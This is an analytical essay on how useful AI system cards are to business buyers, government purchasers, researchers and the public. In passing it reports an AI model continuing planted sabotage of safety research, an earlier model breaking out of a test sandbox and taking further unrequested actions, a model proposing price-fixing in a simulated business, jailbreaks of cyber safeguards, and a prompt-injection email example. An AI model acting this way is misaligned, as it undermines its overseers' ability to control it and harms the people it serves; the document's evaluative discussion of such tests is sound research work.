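An insurer that wants to use a frontier model to summarise claims needs to know how often the summaries will be wrong, how long the developer keeps its customers' data, whether the model will change without warning, and who pays if a mistake costs someone money. A system card gives only part of the information the insurer needs about errors, and little about the rest.

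Most of the figures in a card come from the developer's own tests or from public benchmarks, which may not resemble the insurer's claims. Even a card for a specific product has this limit. The system card for OpenAI's image generator, *ChatGPT Images 2.0*, gives separate and combined detection rates for two filters, one that checks the user's prompt and one that checks the finished picture. These rates are useful to a business worried about offensive pictures, but an automated grader decides which pictures break OpenAI's rules, and a detection rate alone doesn't show how many harmless pictures the filters block. A design studio might care more about wrongly blocked pictures, because each one means a job it couldn't complete.

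Terms on data retention usually appear in privacy policies and contracts, which can also be vague. Wan and colleagues found that the privacy policies of Alibaba, Amazon, Google, Meta and xAI, among others, do not explain whether or how the company removes a user's data from its training data after a deletion request. Anthropic did not make clear what happens to data in models that it is already training or will train later.

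A system card is also a poor guide to version changes, because it describes a model at the time of release. All 13 companies in the Index publish a changelog for their models, but six have no public protocol for releasing new versions and retiring old ones. One of the six is Amazon, which became less open about versioning even though it focuses on business customers and versioning mainly matters to them. In 2024 it promised to notify customers of new versions of its Titan models and give them time to switch. A year later it said it does not publicly disclose versioning protocols for their successors, the Nova models, although its cloud platform labels each model with a lifecycle stage.

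Terms of use cover liability, and all 13 companies publish them. Wan and colleagues point out that these terms can help the companies defend themselves in court, so publishing them serves the seller at least as much as the buyer. OpenAI also covers responsibility in its documentation for developers. Under its *CSAM guidance*, for example, developers are responsible for ensuring that their own users obey the law.

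Business customers can also lose access if a developer decides that they have broken its rules. The GPT-4 system card describes how OpenAI enforces its usage policies, from warnings to suspensions and bans. The card for its later model o3 has much less about enforcement, so a company that had built a product on o3 would have had to look elsewhere to learn what might lead OpenAI to end its access.

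Customers may still get information that a thin public card leaves out. A large buyer can negotiate for it privately, and EU law already requires developers to inform downstream providers. Customers also complain when a product disappoints them, as they did about one of Fable 5's safeguards. But a small business with no bargaining power has to rely largely on what is public.

### The US government as a buyer

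There is little evidence that buyers use cards. In the study of interactive model cards, practitioners described how they would share a card with colleagues, but this is weaker evidence than a purchase that depended on a card. The US federal government is the clearest case of a buyer asking for cards.

The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memorandum of 11 December, requires agencies to request four things whenever they seek to buy a large language model: an acceptable use policy, the developer's "model, system, and/or data cards", user guides, and a way to send the vendor feedback. It describes cards as documents that often summarise the training process, risks and safeguards, and benchmark scores. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their buying rules. They must also make the relevant requirements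 a condition of eligibility and payment, and a vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose its contract.

However, the government wants the cards for a narrow purpose. The memorandum implements an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, and its two principles are that models should be truthful and ideologically neutral. Neither concerns bioweapons or loss of control. California's SB 53 does not cover political bias, so a card could comply with it and still give a federal buyer almost no information about neutrality.

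An agency that needs more can request the results and methods of the vendor's bias tests, the model's standing instructions, and a list of any training that took place outside the United States. It can also ask what the developer changed to comply with another government's regulations, which could include the EU's. These requests are optional, and the memorandum discourages agencies from demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights. Agencies often buy through resellers, and the Office of Management and Budget accepts that a reseller may have less information to provide because it depends on the developer's cooperation.

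Eight days after the memorandum came out, the law firm Crowell & Moring alerted contractors to their new documentation duties in *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025). In May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) sent its own buyers an acquisition letter on the two principles. But the request for a card is easy to meet, since most leading developers already publish one. The basic request does not require a card to include any particular test, and Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, objects that the policy lets vendors evaluate themselves and provides only weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The memorandum also exempts national security systems and expires after two years unless the budget office extends it. It makes federal buyers official readers of system cards, but there is no sign yet that any developer has rewritten a card for them.

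### A card with the error rates that deployers need

In November 2026 OpenAI published a card that is much more useful to the organisations deploying the model. The model is a classifier, a program that estimates whether an image contains child sexual abuse. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced the tool, which is free to organisations it approves. Platforms already compare uploads with digital fingerprints of known abuse images, but new images have no fingerprint to match, so platforms need classifiers to find them.

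The OpenAI (2026) card has sections on intended uses, performance by demographic group, tests on real uploads, trials by outside partners, and known limitations. This is close to what Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2018, and Mitchell welcomed the card. In *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026), she and four co-writers explain that a deployer can use figures like those in the card to decide how suspicious an image must look before the system flags it, and when to bring in a human reviewer.

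The most troubling figure is that the classifier's main signal caught about 61% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, against 85–90% for the other racial groups. Platforms that know this can lower their threshold or add human checks; otherwise they may assume that they protect all children equally. Competing developers don't publish such figures, so outsiders can't tell whether their classifiers do better. Rodriguez and colleagues think that fear of criticism and liability keeps companies from publishing them.

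Deployers also need to know what share of the flagged images will be harmless. This depends on how rare abuse images are among the uploads, so a laboratory test can be badly misleading. For example, if a classifier catches 90% of abuse images and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, about 99% of its flags would be correct in a test set with equal numbers of each. On a platform where one upload in 10,000 is abusive, a million uploads would include 100 abuse images. The classifier would catch 90 of them and also flag about 10,000 harmless images, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct. A platform that used the test-set figure to decide how many reviewers to hire would hire far too few.

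ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) says that OpenAI's card explains why the two kinds of result differ. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports another OpenAI estimate, for images that people had uploaded to the company's own services. On these, the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than OpenAI's existing tool while finding about as much abuse. Each flag would therefore be about twice as likely to be right. Partners' results varied with the setting. Reviewers at fal, one of the early partners, confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material, while at invideo AI one flagged case in four led to a ban. These two figures measure different things, so a new deployer would still need to run its own trial.

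ROOST, a non-profit that makes free safety tools, has an interest in the classifier's success because it built the classifier into its moderation software, Coop. It still lists the weaknesses that OpenAI reported, including poorer results on images of the youngest children and no testing on video.

Some evidence suggests that deployers helped bring about this card. Earlier in 2026, people from ROOST, Hugging Face and Cornell called for such cards in Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, arguing that widely used classifiers were "black boxes". ROOST also designed Coop to display a model card for every outside tool, with empty fields where the supplier has provided nothing, which gives companies that want to reach Coop's users a reason to fill them in. OpenAI has not said that either step influenced it, but the people who asked for the card were among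 those who would use it, and it answers many of their questions.

A frontier developer can't simply copy this format. OpenAI could measure how often the classifier fails, and for whom, because it does only one job, but a general-purpose model does thousands, and no card could list an error rate for each. Developers do know which uses are most common among their customers, though, and they could report failure rates for a few of those, with the same warnings about where the figures stop applying.

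## Can researchers check what the cards claim?

Researchers can check some of what system cards claim, but often not the results that matter most for safety. A business can try a model on its own documents before buying, but a researcher who wants to check a claim that a model outscored expert virologists needs the same questions, the same version of the model and a similar set-up. Without them, the researcher can only judge whether the method sounds reasonable.

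### What a researcher needs

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society, and arrived at 28 criteria. For someone who wants to check a result, these come down to seven things:

- the test questions, or at least a sample, because a "bioweapons knowledge" test could ask for simple facts or for a plan
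- the exact version of the model and any safeguards in place, because a model that refuses to answer can look less capable than it is
- the prompts, tools and computing time that the testers gave the model, all of which can change its score
- the number of runs and the margin of error
- the scoring method, including who or what did the marking
- the human baseline, including who the people were and how they took the test
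- the threshold for concern, meaning the result that would have changed the company's conclusion

STREAM covers how well a company describes a test, not how good the test is. McCaslin and colleagues accept that even a very detailed report may not let outsiders repeat every result, because the company may have used a private version of the model or a private test. Some details could also help an attacker. In those cases, they want the company to show the details to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and print that body's statement in the report. Readers would then rely on a body that had seen the evidence, which is weaker than repeating the test but better than relying on the company alone.

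### Two biology results from the June 2026 card

In its card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of virology questions that include images. Human experts averaged 0.221. Anthropic uses the test to help judge whether a model has reached CB-1, its term for the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons.

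The card has a better-documented result from a task that Anthropic ran with Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company. The model receives RNA sequences, each with a score from an experiment that is not described to it. It must predict the scores of other sequences and then design new ones that score as high as possible. The task is relevant to CB-2, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons.

| What a researcher needs | Virology test | RNA task |
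|---|---|---|
| Test questions | No sample | Unpublished, but the card explains the task |
| Model version | An earlier version without the usual training to refuse harmful requests | The final Mythos 5 |
| Prompts and tools | The card refers readers to earlier cards | No prompt, but limits on time, tools and text |
| Number of runs | None given in the text | Eight per model |
| Scoring method | "Multiple-choice" | Two measures, both defined, with grading by Dyno |
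| Human baseline | An average, with no account of the experts | 57 people, told to spend two to three hours at most |
| Threshold for concern | Matching the experts' average | Beating three-quarters of the people, then beating the best of them |

The vague scoring entry for the virology test matters because it leaves unclear which form of the test Mythos 5 took. The test has an easier form, in which the model picks the one correct answer, and a harder form, in which it must find every correct answer. The experts took the harder form, so if Mythos 5 took the easier one, the comparison would overstate the model's performance relative to theirs. Earlier cards may settle this, but a researcher has to look them up.

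The threshold isn't much help either. Three earlier Claude models in the same comparison scored between 0.47 and 0.57, all more than twice the experts' average. Anthropic adds that it would have treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities by default, without "compelling evidence to the contrary", but doesn't describe what such evidence would look like. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's safety framework in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), and urges the company to replace its qualitative thresholds with numerical ones tied to risk.

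The gaps in the virology result matter little, because Anthropic assumed the worst and applied the safeguards anyway. The RNA task needs closer checking, because Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 falls short of CB-2 despite doing very well on the task. The model's predictions beat the 90th percentile of the human participants, and in one of its eight runs it designed a better sequence than any participant did.

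A researcher can learn a lot from this account but can't repeat the test. Dyno's sequences are unpublished, which is sensible because a model can't have memorised them in training. Mythos 5 is open only to vetted partners, and Fable 5 blocks advanced biology work. STREAM recommends a statement from an independent body that has examined the set-up. That would help, but Anthropic's account of the task does not include one.

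### How three 2025 cards scored

Two months after STREAM came out, three of its writers used it to grade the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most of the tests, two of the writers worked separately before all three met to settle disagreements. They also invited the companies to object. The reports predate the standard, so a low grade does not mean that a company broke a promise.

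Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, found that even the best-documented tests left out a lot. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to its best-reported test, Anthropic met 11 of 23, and Google met no more than 5 of 19. Seven of the criteria went unmet in every test. No company printed a sample question, fully described how it had prompted the model, or specified what evidence would have overturned its conclusion.

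The virology test shows how such gaps can mislead readers. OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59% on the easier form, which suggested that o3 was no more capable. SecureBio, which helped create the test, later gave both models the harder form, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had disclosed which form it used, but not that the easier form might hide a difference between the models.

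Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, Gemini beat the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on three more, although the experts had taken the harder form of the virology test. Readers of Google's chart could see steady progress but not that the model had reached expert level.

Reed and colleagues chose these reports partly because they were among the most detailed available. Some other developers had published too little to grade, or nothing. The study covers three reports, and only their tests with set questions, so it can't show whether reporting on cyberattacks or deception is any better. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed. The RNA task supports this, but a year later Anthropic still gave no sample question for the virology test.

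### Simula's reading of the whole card

The Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, reviewed the whole June 2026 card. Michael Riegler led the review, which compared the card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* summarises the findings. It appeared while both models were offline under the US export order, so outsiders could not have repeated any of the tests at the time.

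The centre found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the card's strongest benchmark results even with access. Some depend on Anthropic's own testing software or proprietary methods, and others need large computing budgets or settings that the public programming interface does not offer. Anthropic's in-house version of OSS-Fuzz, in which a model tries to find and exploit flaws in 228 open-source projects, fits this description. The projects are public, but Anthropic built the test. In its launch announcement, Anthropic also claimed that a model trained by Mythos 5 had outperformed one published in *Science*, and said the results would follow "in the coming months".

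Simula found similar practices at OpenAI and Google. It credited Anthropic with telling readers more than either company about how its model compares with rivals' models and about contamination, which is the overlap between test questions and training data. But it also found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about contamination.

The centre's most serious charge is that Anthropic reported safety regressions "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". Its main example comes from the UK AI Security Institute, which tested whether Mythos 5 would sabotage AI safety research. In one version of the test, the model started partway through a task in which the assistant appeared to have already begun the sabotage. Mythos 5 continued it 14% of the time, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% for both Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

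Simula is right about where Anthropic put this result. The card's executive summary describes the model's behaviour as "roughly comparable" to that of Opus 4.8 and more aligned than that of other developers' models. The summary leaves out the sabotage result, which Anthropic mentions without figures on page 53 and reports in full on page 130. Anthropic argues that the planted start makes the test artificial and that the result is not "actively dangerous". That may be right, but someone who reads only the summary can't judge whether it is.

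Simula's own summary, however, describes Mythos 5 as about seven times more likely to compromise safety research than older versions, but does not mention the planted start. When the institute ran the test without the planted start, Mythos 5 did not sabotage anything. The institute called the 14% figure noteworthy but was uncertain what it meant for real use. These details come from the institute's statement, which Anthropic printed at length, so readers can check the critic's claims as well as the company's.

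Two of Simula's other examples are weaker. The centre notes that the model became worse at handling self-harm, but Anthropic acknowledges this in the executive summary. Simula also describes the model and its safeguards as less effective against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, but the results are mixed. Mythos 5 set a record on an outside benchmark for these attacks, but scored between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on Anthropic's coding and computer-use safety tests.

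The cybersecurity results fit Simula's charge better, although its summary doesn't mention them. Anthropic's executive summary describes breaking Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". The UK institute found a way to get answers to single questions about cyberattacks in a few hours. After about two more days, it could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but it could not reliably get a complete one. Nobody in Anthropic's public contest found a method that worked across tasks in roughly 100,000 attempts. Anthropic's description is defensible, but a researcher would want to know how quickly the institute got those first answers.

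### Who did the testing, and with what access?

A result also depends on who ran the test, how much time they had and who paid them. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) examined how often evaluation reports disclose these details. They scored 20 reports on advanced models from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by third-party evaluators. On each of nine topics, they gave a report 2 points for a full account, 1 for a minimal one and 0 if it didn't mention the topic.

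| Topic | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|
| Limitations | 1.30 |
| What the testers evaluated | 1.25 |
| How they did it | 1.15 |
| Reasons for their choices | 1.10 |
| Review and communication | 1.10 |
| Who the testers were | 0.75 |
| Assumptions | 0.56 |
| Access and resources | 0.35 |
| How the company chose and paid testers | 0.15 |

The reports described the test itself fairly well but the circumstances around it poorly. Only seven specified the testers' access, time or computing resources. Only three discussed how the people involved were chosen or paid, and they mostly covered the people who provided the human baseline. None stated when its findings would go out of date.

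The seven reports by outside evaluators averaged about 1.0 across all topics, compared with 0.8 for the 13 by developers. The small gap suggests that the omissions are partly a habit of the whole field. One person who writes such reports told Staufer and colleagues that testers may lack time for these details, or may assume that a good technical account is enough without them. The scores measure only disclosure, so a report could earn full marks for outside review by stating that it had none.

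Access limited how confident METR could be in its conclusions in the June 2026 card. METR judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. But its tests could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities, and METR wrote that a more confident assessment would need more time, evaluations and information from Anthropic. Anthropic printed these caveats, but its summary of METR's findings as "consistent with our own determination", though accurate, leaves them out.

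### Why a complete card can still be uncheckable

Some studies count how many topics a company covers. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) built an automated system that searches the web for a model's documentation. Three language models then rate the coverage of each topic as detailed, merely mentioned or absent, and the system uses the majority rating. Topics related to safety count most toward the score. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3.

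xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic all reached about 80% of the possible score, while most providers fell below 60%. The largest loss of points was for deceptive behaviour, where the 50 models together missed 148 of a possible 200 points. Hallucinations, meaning confident false statements, came next with 124 points lost, followed by child safety with 116. The researchers also read 100 model cards from Hugging Face and found that information on how to use a model appeared under 97 different headings, which makes it hard for anyone to compare cards.

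xAI is among the leaders in the Atlas but tied for last in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index. The scores do not contradict each other, because the two studies cover different topics. But the Atlas gives a company credit for writing about jailbreaks or bioweapons in detail, whether or not a reader could repeat the tests. Only IBM's risk tests met the Index's criterion for repeatability.

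### Are researchers the main readers anyway?

There is a good case that the cards are written for researchers. Large parts of Anthropic's June 2026 card would interest hardly anyone else. For example, it describes ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill in which the model faces 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser and can reach up to 16 milestones on the way to a full attack. The test also shuffles the computer's memory layout between checks so that a model can't pass by memorising an address. These details might be useful to a researcher designing the next test, but a business doesn't need them to choose a model.

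Anthropic also admits mistakes that only specialists would notice. It reports that technical errors in a small fraction of training episodes let the training process score the model's private reasoning. Researchers try to avoid this because it can teach a model to hide its reasoning. Anthropic also found faults in its earlier biology tests of Opus 4.8 and published corrected scores, though the differences were very small.

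Some of the outside findings are also unflattering. Andon Labs had Fable 5 run a simulated vending-machine business against Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices, after describing price-fixing in its reasoning as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". A company writing purely to attract customers would probably have left this result out.

The experts Staufer and colleagues interviewed also thought that evaluation reports assume a technical audience and that auditors use them more than policymakers do. This is modest support, since there were only ten interviews, all before the longest cards appeared.

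A company can write for researchers without giving them what they need to check its work. McCaslin and colleagues observe that developers often present dangerous-capability tests in the style of scientific papers but leave out basic details of their methods. Even when a company supplies those details, researchers may not have access to the model.

The measures that keep attackers from using a model's hacking skills can also stop researchers from confirming how good those skills are, as happened with ExploitBench. Outside researchers created the test, and Anthropic used their standard software, described the settings and gave the number of trials. But Mythos 5 is restricted, so anyone trying to repeat the result would have to use Fable 5. When Anthropic ran the test on Fable 5, the safeguards flagged 407 of the 410 attempts.

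Ordinary abilities are easier to test, but outsiders still had trouble. DeepLearning.AI reported in *Claude's Benchmark Problems* that most evaluators used the programming interface, where a flagged question produced a refusal. They could count the refusal as a failure, which measured the model, or let the older Opus 4.8 answer instead, which measured the product. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the switch to Opus 4.8 appeared only in a separate log, so a tester who didn't check it could have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work.

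Outsiders also don't always document their tests well enough for others to repeat them. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) collected 213 published results for OpenAI's GPT-5, of which 87% came from third parties. For 95% of the 213 results, the report left out one or both of the basic settings that control how random the model's answers can be and how long they can run. On one mathematics test, three organisations reported GPT-5 scores ranging from 84.7% to 98.9%, and the differences are hard to explain without those settings.

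Some safety results are easier to check. Petri, a free tool that the non-profit Meridian Labs maintains, puts models through simulated conversations and scores them for deception, flattery and cooperation with misuse. Meridian and the UK institute ran it on Mythos 5 and on models from other companies, using the same 173 scenarios. Any researcher can run Petri on a model that is open to the public. Petri is less realistic than Anthropic's private version because it has no real tools or records of real work to draw on. The private version can use copies of the company's own code.

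For the most dangerous capabilities, wider public access could do more harm than good, so the few evaluators to whom companies give access do much of the checking. These evaluators also depend on the company's help. The UK institute made its sabotage test more realistic with new methods that need information about the model's word choices, which Anthropic does not offer to the public. Another laboratory might therefore be unable to run the same test, even after reading the institute's account.

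## Can the public, journalists and policymakers use them?

Few people outside the field could use a system card unaided, so the public learns about its contents mostly from summaries. Researchers can usually follow the description of a test, even if they lack the access to repeat it. A reporter or a legislator's aide has to find the results that matter and work out what they mean. Companies, journalists and independent reviewers write summaries that help with this, but they often leave out important qualifications.

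### More than two hours per card

*Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026), published in the newsletter Free Systems, covers about 476,000 words from 22 model and system cards. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words. An adult reading at an ordinary speed of 240 words a minute would need just over two hours to read a system card of that length and 33 hours to read the whole collection.

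Anthropic's cards are the longest on average. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, the project's website, covers 28 models from nine companies. It lists OpenAI's longest card in the collection, for GPT-6 Astra, at 28,000 words, which is shorter than the average system card.

Cards also differ in what they cover. Some consist largely of capability scores, while others give more space to safety tests, the model's behaviour or the decision to release it. xAI published nothing extensive until Grok 4.6, in August 2026. Even when two companies report the same test, they may have given their models different tools or used different parts of the test. A legislator therefore can't tell which of two models is safer just by comparing their cards.

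Journalists like to confirm a claim with a second source, but test scores usually don't have one. *Evaluation Cards* gathered about 100,000 published results and found that 98% of model-test pairs had results from only one organisation. Where several organisations had reported comparable scores, the scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold about half the time.

Campsie and colleagues responded by trying to fit the most useful evidence about each model onto something like a Pokémon card. The GPT-6 Astra card includes a capability rating of 99 and a note that the model left a good deal of work unfinished in tests of business tasks. Anyone can read the card in a minute, but a single rating hides the differences in test conditions that made the original system cards hard to compare.

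### What the company's own summaries keep

The executive summary of Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Opus 5.5 includes bad news. Anthropic compared several of its models as agents that write code and operate computers, and reports that Opus 5.5 "refused malicious requests at the lowest rate". A journalist would find this within the first three pages.

The vocabulary is a bigger obstacle. Anthropic briefly explains some terms, but readers still have to know what a "critical-severity jailbreak" is, or why a "sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration" would matter. Summaries can also contain errors. For just over two weeks in June, the executive summary for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 listed alignment risk as "low", while the body of the card listed it as "very low", until Anthropic corrected the summary.

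Anthropic's Transparency Hub condenses each card into a web page that is much easier to read. It explains prompt injection, for example, by describing an email with hidden instructions for Claude to forward the user's private messages to an attacker. Many results come with a section number, so readers can look them up in the full card.

The Hub is also more informative than the executive summary in one respect. In the Opus 5.5 summary, Anthropic writes that its assessment "remains" that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low. The Hub entry for Claude Sonnet 5.5 explains that Anthropic raised this estimate from very low to low in August, because incidents during cybersecurity testing had made the company less certain. Someone who read only the summary could easily think the estimate had not changed.

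Anthropic features different safety tests for different models. The Sonnet 5.5 entry covers political even-handedness and honesty, the Haiku 5.5 entry covers elections and safety as an agent, and the Opus 5.5 entry covers conversations about eating disorders. Most of the featured results for Sonnet and Haiku are improvements on earlier models, though Anthropic does report exceptions, such as Sonnet 5.5 giving slightly more wrong answers to factual questions than Sonnet 5. But a company that chooses which tests to feature for each model can choose the ones with flattering results, and lay readers can't tell whether it did. Featuring the same tests for every model would remove that doubt and make the models easier to compare.

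Parts of the Hub are still hard to understand. For example, it lists capability index scores of 167.93 for Sonnet 5.5 and 169.12 for Opus 5.5 without explaining whether that difference is large.

### Reviewers who read the whole card

Independent reviewers provide criticism, which no company summary can. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, goes through Anthropic's November card section by section. One of the review's headings is "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2", which refers to Anthropic's threshold for AI that can automate research. Campsie and colleagues admire such reviews, which they call "often book-length", but also see the work involved as a sign of how hard the cards have become to read.

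These reviews are themselves many thousands of words long, so they mostly help people who are already interested. Mowshowitz has covered so many cards that the November review concentrates on what is new, which suits regular readers better than a journalist covering their first release. The reviews also include the reviewer's opinions along with the facts, which can be valuable as long as readers can tell the two apart.

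### How an escape lost its footnotes

Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview contains a finding that was bound to be widely repeated. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*, a forum post, reproduces the passage. Testers gave an earlier, internal version of the model a "sandbox", a computer with very limited access to the outside world. A simulated user told the model to try to break out and message the researcher running the test. The model succeeded, then took what Anthropic called "additional, more concerning actions".

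Footnotes in a forum copy of the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* narrow the claim considerably. The sandbox was separate from the system that ran the model. The model did not show that it could reach Anthropic's internal systems or its own weights, the numerical values it would need to operate independently. Anthropic therefore wrote that the incident did not show the model "fully escaping containment". According to another footnote, the researcher found out from an unexpected email while eating a sandwich in a park.

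*Section 1*, an online digest of the card's opening pages, describes the abstract's main points as a leap in benchmark scores and the decision not to make the model generally available because of its cybersecurity skills. Anyone who wanted to know about the sandbox had to read much further or rely on someone who had.

Vellum's *Everything You Need to Know About Claude Mythos*, a software company's guide, lists the finding under the heading "The Sandbox Escape". The heading omits that the model was told to escape, that it was an earlier version, and that it got only so far. The text below mentions the instruction but attributes the escape to "Mythos" without specifying the version. Another item, "The Sandwich Park Email", describes the model writing to a park's office to reserve space for an event. This appears to be a garbled account of the researcher's lunch.

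The most serious loss is the footnote about weights. Without it, a reader can't tell whether a model broke out of a test computer or escaped from its developer.

Commentators also stated Anthropic's reason for limiting the release more strongly than Anthropic had. The company had cited the model's "dual-use" skills, which help both attackers and defenders, and had given the model to partners for defensive work. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, wrote that a general release would give attackers ways into "essentially all the software on Earth". Thomas Friedman then wrote a *New York Times* column about the model. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, complained that the column had alarmed millions of readers.

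News coverage soon moved on to the argument between companies. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* describes the model as reportedly powerful enough to get past the security of large organisations, but its headline is about a rival chief executive's opinion. Someone who read only the headline would learn nothing about what Anthropic had tested.

### What studies of readers have found

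The best evidence on comprehension comes from much simpler documents. *Interactive Model Cards* (2022) tested a standard model card on 20 analysts who used machine learning at work but had no degree-level training in it. The card described a small program that judges whether text is positive or negative, and almost half of the analysts could not correctly explain what the program did. Three of those who got it right were not confident in their answer. One analyst said they would "lose patience after 30-40 seconds" if finding an answer took much effort.

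Part of the confusion was because the program had two cards, one for the original model and one for the adapted version. The vocabulary also misled people. One analyst took "bias" to mean a statistical fault in the model, unrelated to discrimination. When the researchers offered a redesigned card with plainer language and a clear statement of purpose, 18 of the 20 found it easier to understand.

Policymakers have heard similar complaints for years. NTIA, a US government agency, asked the public about AI accountability, and its *AI System Disclosures* (2024) likened inconsistent technical documents to dense privacy notices that burden consumers. Researchers at Berkeley had told the agency that long cards were important but "not serving the needs of users or affected people and communities". The groups that wrote in also disagreed about who the documents should be for. The US Chamber of Commerce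 wanted one kind of card to suit the "average person", while the Association for Computing Machinery thought such documents should help experts and people with training.

Brooks, Huang and Mace proposed a short card for policymakers in *AI Model Cards for a Policy Audience*, a December 2024 paper for the Aspen Strategy Group. They thought existing cards might be "largely inscrutable for laypeople". Their card would cover a model's purpose, data, performance and limits, its likely effects on society, and how it compares with foreign competitors.

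As an example, Brooks and colleagues rewrote part of Meta's card for Llama 3.1. Meta called the model an "auto-regressive language model that uses an optimized transformer architecture". Their version explains that the model learns relationships between pieces of text and uses them to predict what comes next. This is clearer, but it leaves out the amount of training data and Meta's stated aim of making the model helpful and safe. It also adds a claim, absent from the passage they quote, that nobody monitored the basic training by hand. They did not test whether policymakers understood their version better.

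Their other example shows that plain words are not enough. The card for one popular image model warned of "strongly discomforting and disturbing content" in the training data but did not mention that a study had found child sexual abuse material there.

A newer experiment did test a short document against a long one. In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) recruited 235 people in the United States, including a group of 105 that matched the population by age, sex and race. Participants read a short card about one imaginary supermarket system and a full report about another; the two systems were a checkout that recognises faces and a camera that reads number plates. After each document, they wrote an email supporting or opposing the system. Two of the researchers scored the emails out of 5 without knowing which document the writer had used.

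| Readers | Average score with report | Average score with card | Preferred the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 58% |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 58% |
| General public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 70% |

Members of the public using the card outscored both groups of specialists using the report, although the public's task was slightly different. All three groups also finished faster with the card.

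The scores reflect how specific and well argued an email was, not whether its writer reached a sound judgement. Some participants found the card too simple for a complex decision, and Bogucka and colleagues do not think cards can replace full reports when readers need detailed evidence. A supermarket checkout is also much easier to summarise than a general-purpose model. In a smaller pilot study, *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture* (2025), practitioners likewise preferred cards with a fixed structure, but the researchers caution that the result isn't definitive.

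Bogucka and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which non-experts found a short model card easier to understand than a long one, but trusted the AI slightly less after reading the short one. If this holds for system cards, a company could gain some trust from a long document that most people never finish.

None of these studies tested a frontier system card on the public, so nobody knows how much a lay reader would get from one. The results for shorter and simpler documents are not encouraging.

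### Are the frightening results advertising?

Some critics think Anthropic includes the dramatic findings to impress people. A model that can break into secure systems must be very capable, and Anthropic sells capable models. Banks and software companies might pay a lot for a tool that finds their weaknesses before an attacker does.

Schneier, a well-known security researcher, argued in the video interview *Claude Mythos Is Mostly "Marketing Hype"* that, on the evidence available at the time, many smaller models were just as capable. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus describes a routine of "Scare, hype, release. And repeat." He traces it to 2019, when OpenAI held back its GPT-2 model as too dangerous to release. Several of the people responsible later went to Anthropic, including Dario Amodei, now its chief executive. *Against credulous AI hype* calls release documents in general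 "advertising designed primarily to attract customers and investors", though it accepts that much of what they report may be true.

Other accusers have interests of their own. Sam Altman, who accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" on a podcast, runs its main competitor. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused the company of "fear-mongering" while the two sides disagreed about regulation. Still, 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* notes that many of the industry's harshest critics would agree with Sacks that such talk is self-serving, because it makes AI companies seem more powerful and valuable.

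Amodei replied to Sacks that Anthropic would keep being "honest and straightforward". He gave a fuller answer in August 2026, in remarks that Willison (2026) quotes. Amodei accepted that the public has a negative view of AI but did not think warnings were the main cause. He blamed decades of distrust of companies, governments and the technology industry. He argued that a "glitzy marketing campaign with a positive spin" would not help because most people now find promises such as curing cancer deceptive.

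This is a reasonable answer to people who want Anthropic to be more cheerful, but it doesn't address Schneier and Marcus's charge that the warnings serve as publicity. The same warning could put off a worried parent and attract a bank's head of security.

### How to tell publicity from candour

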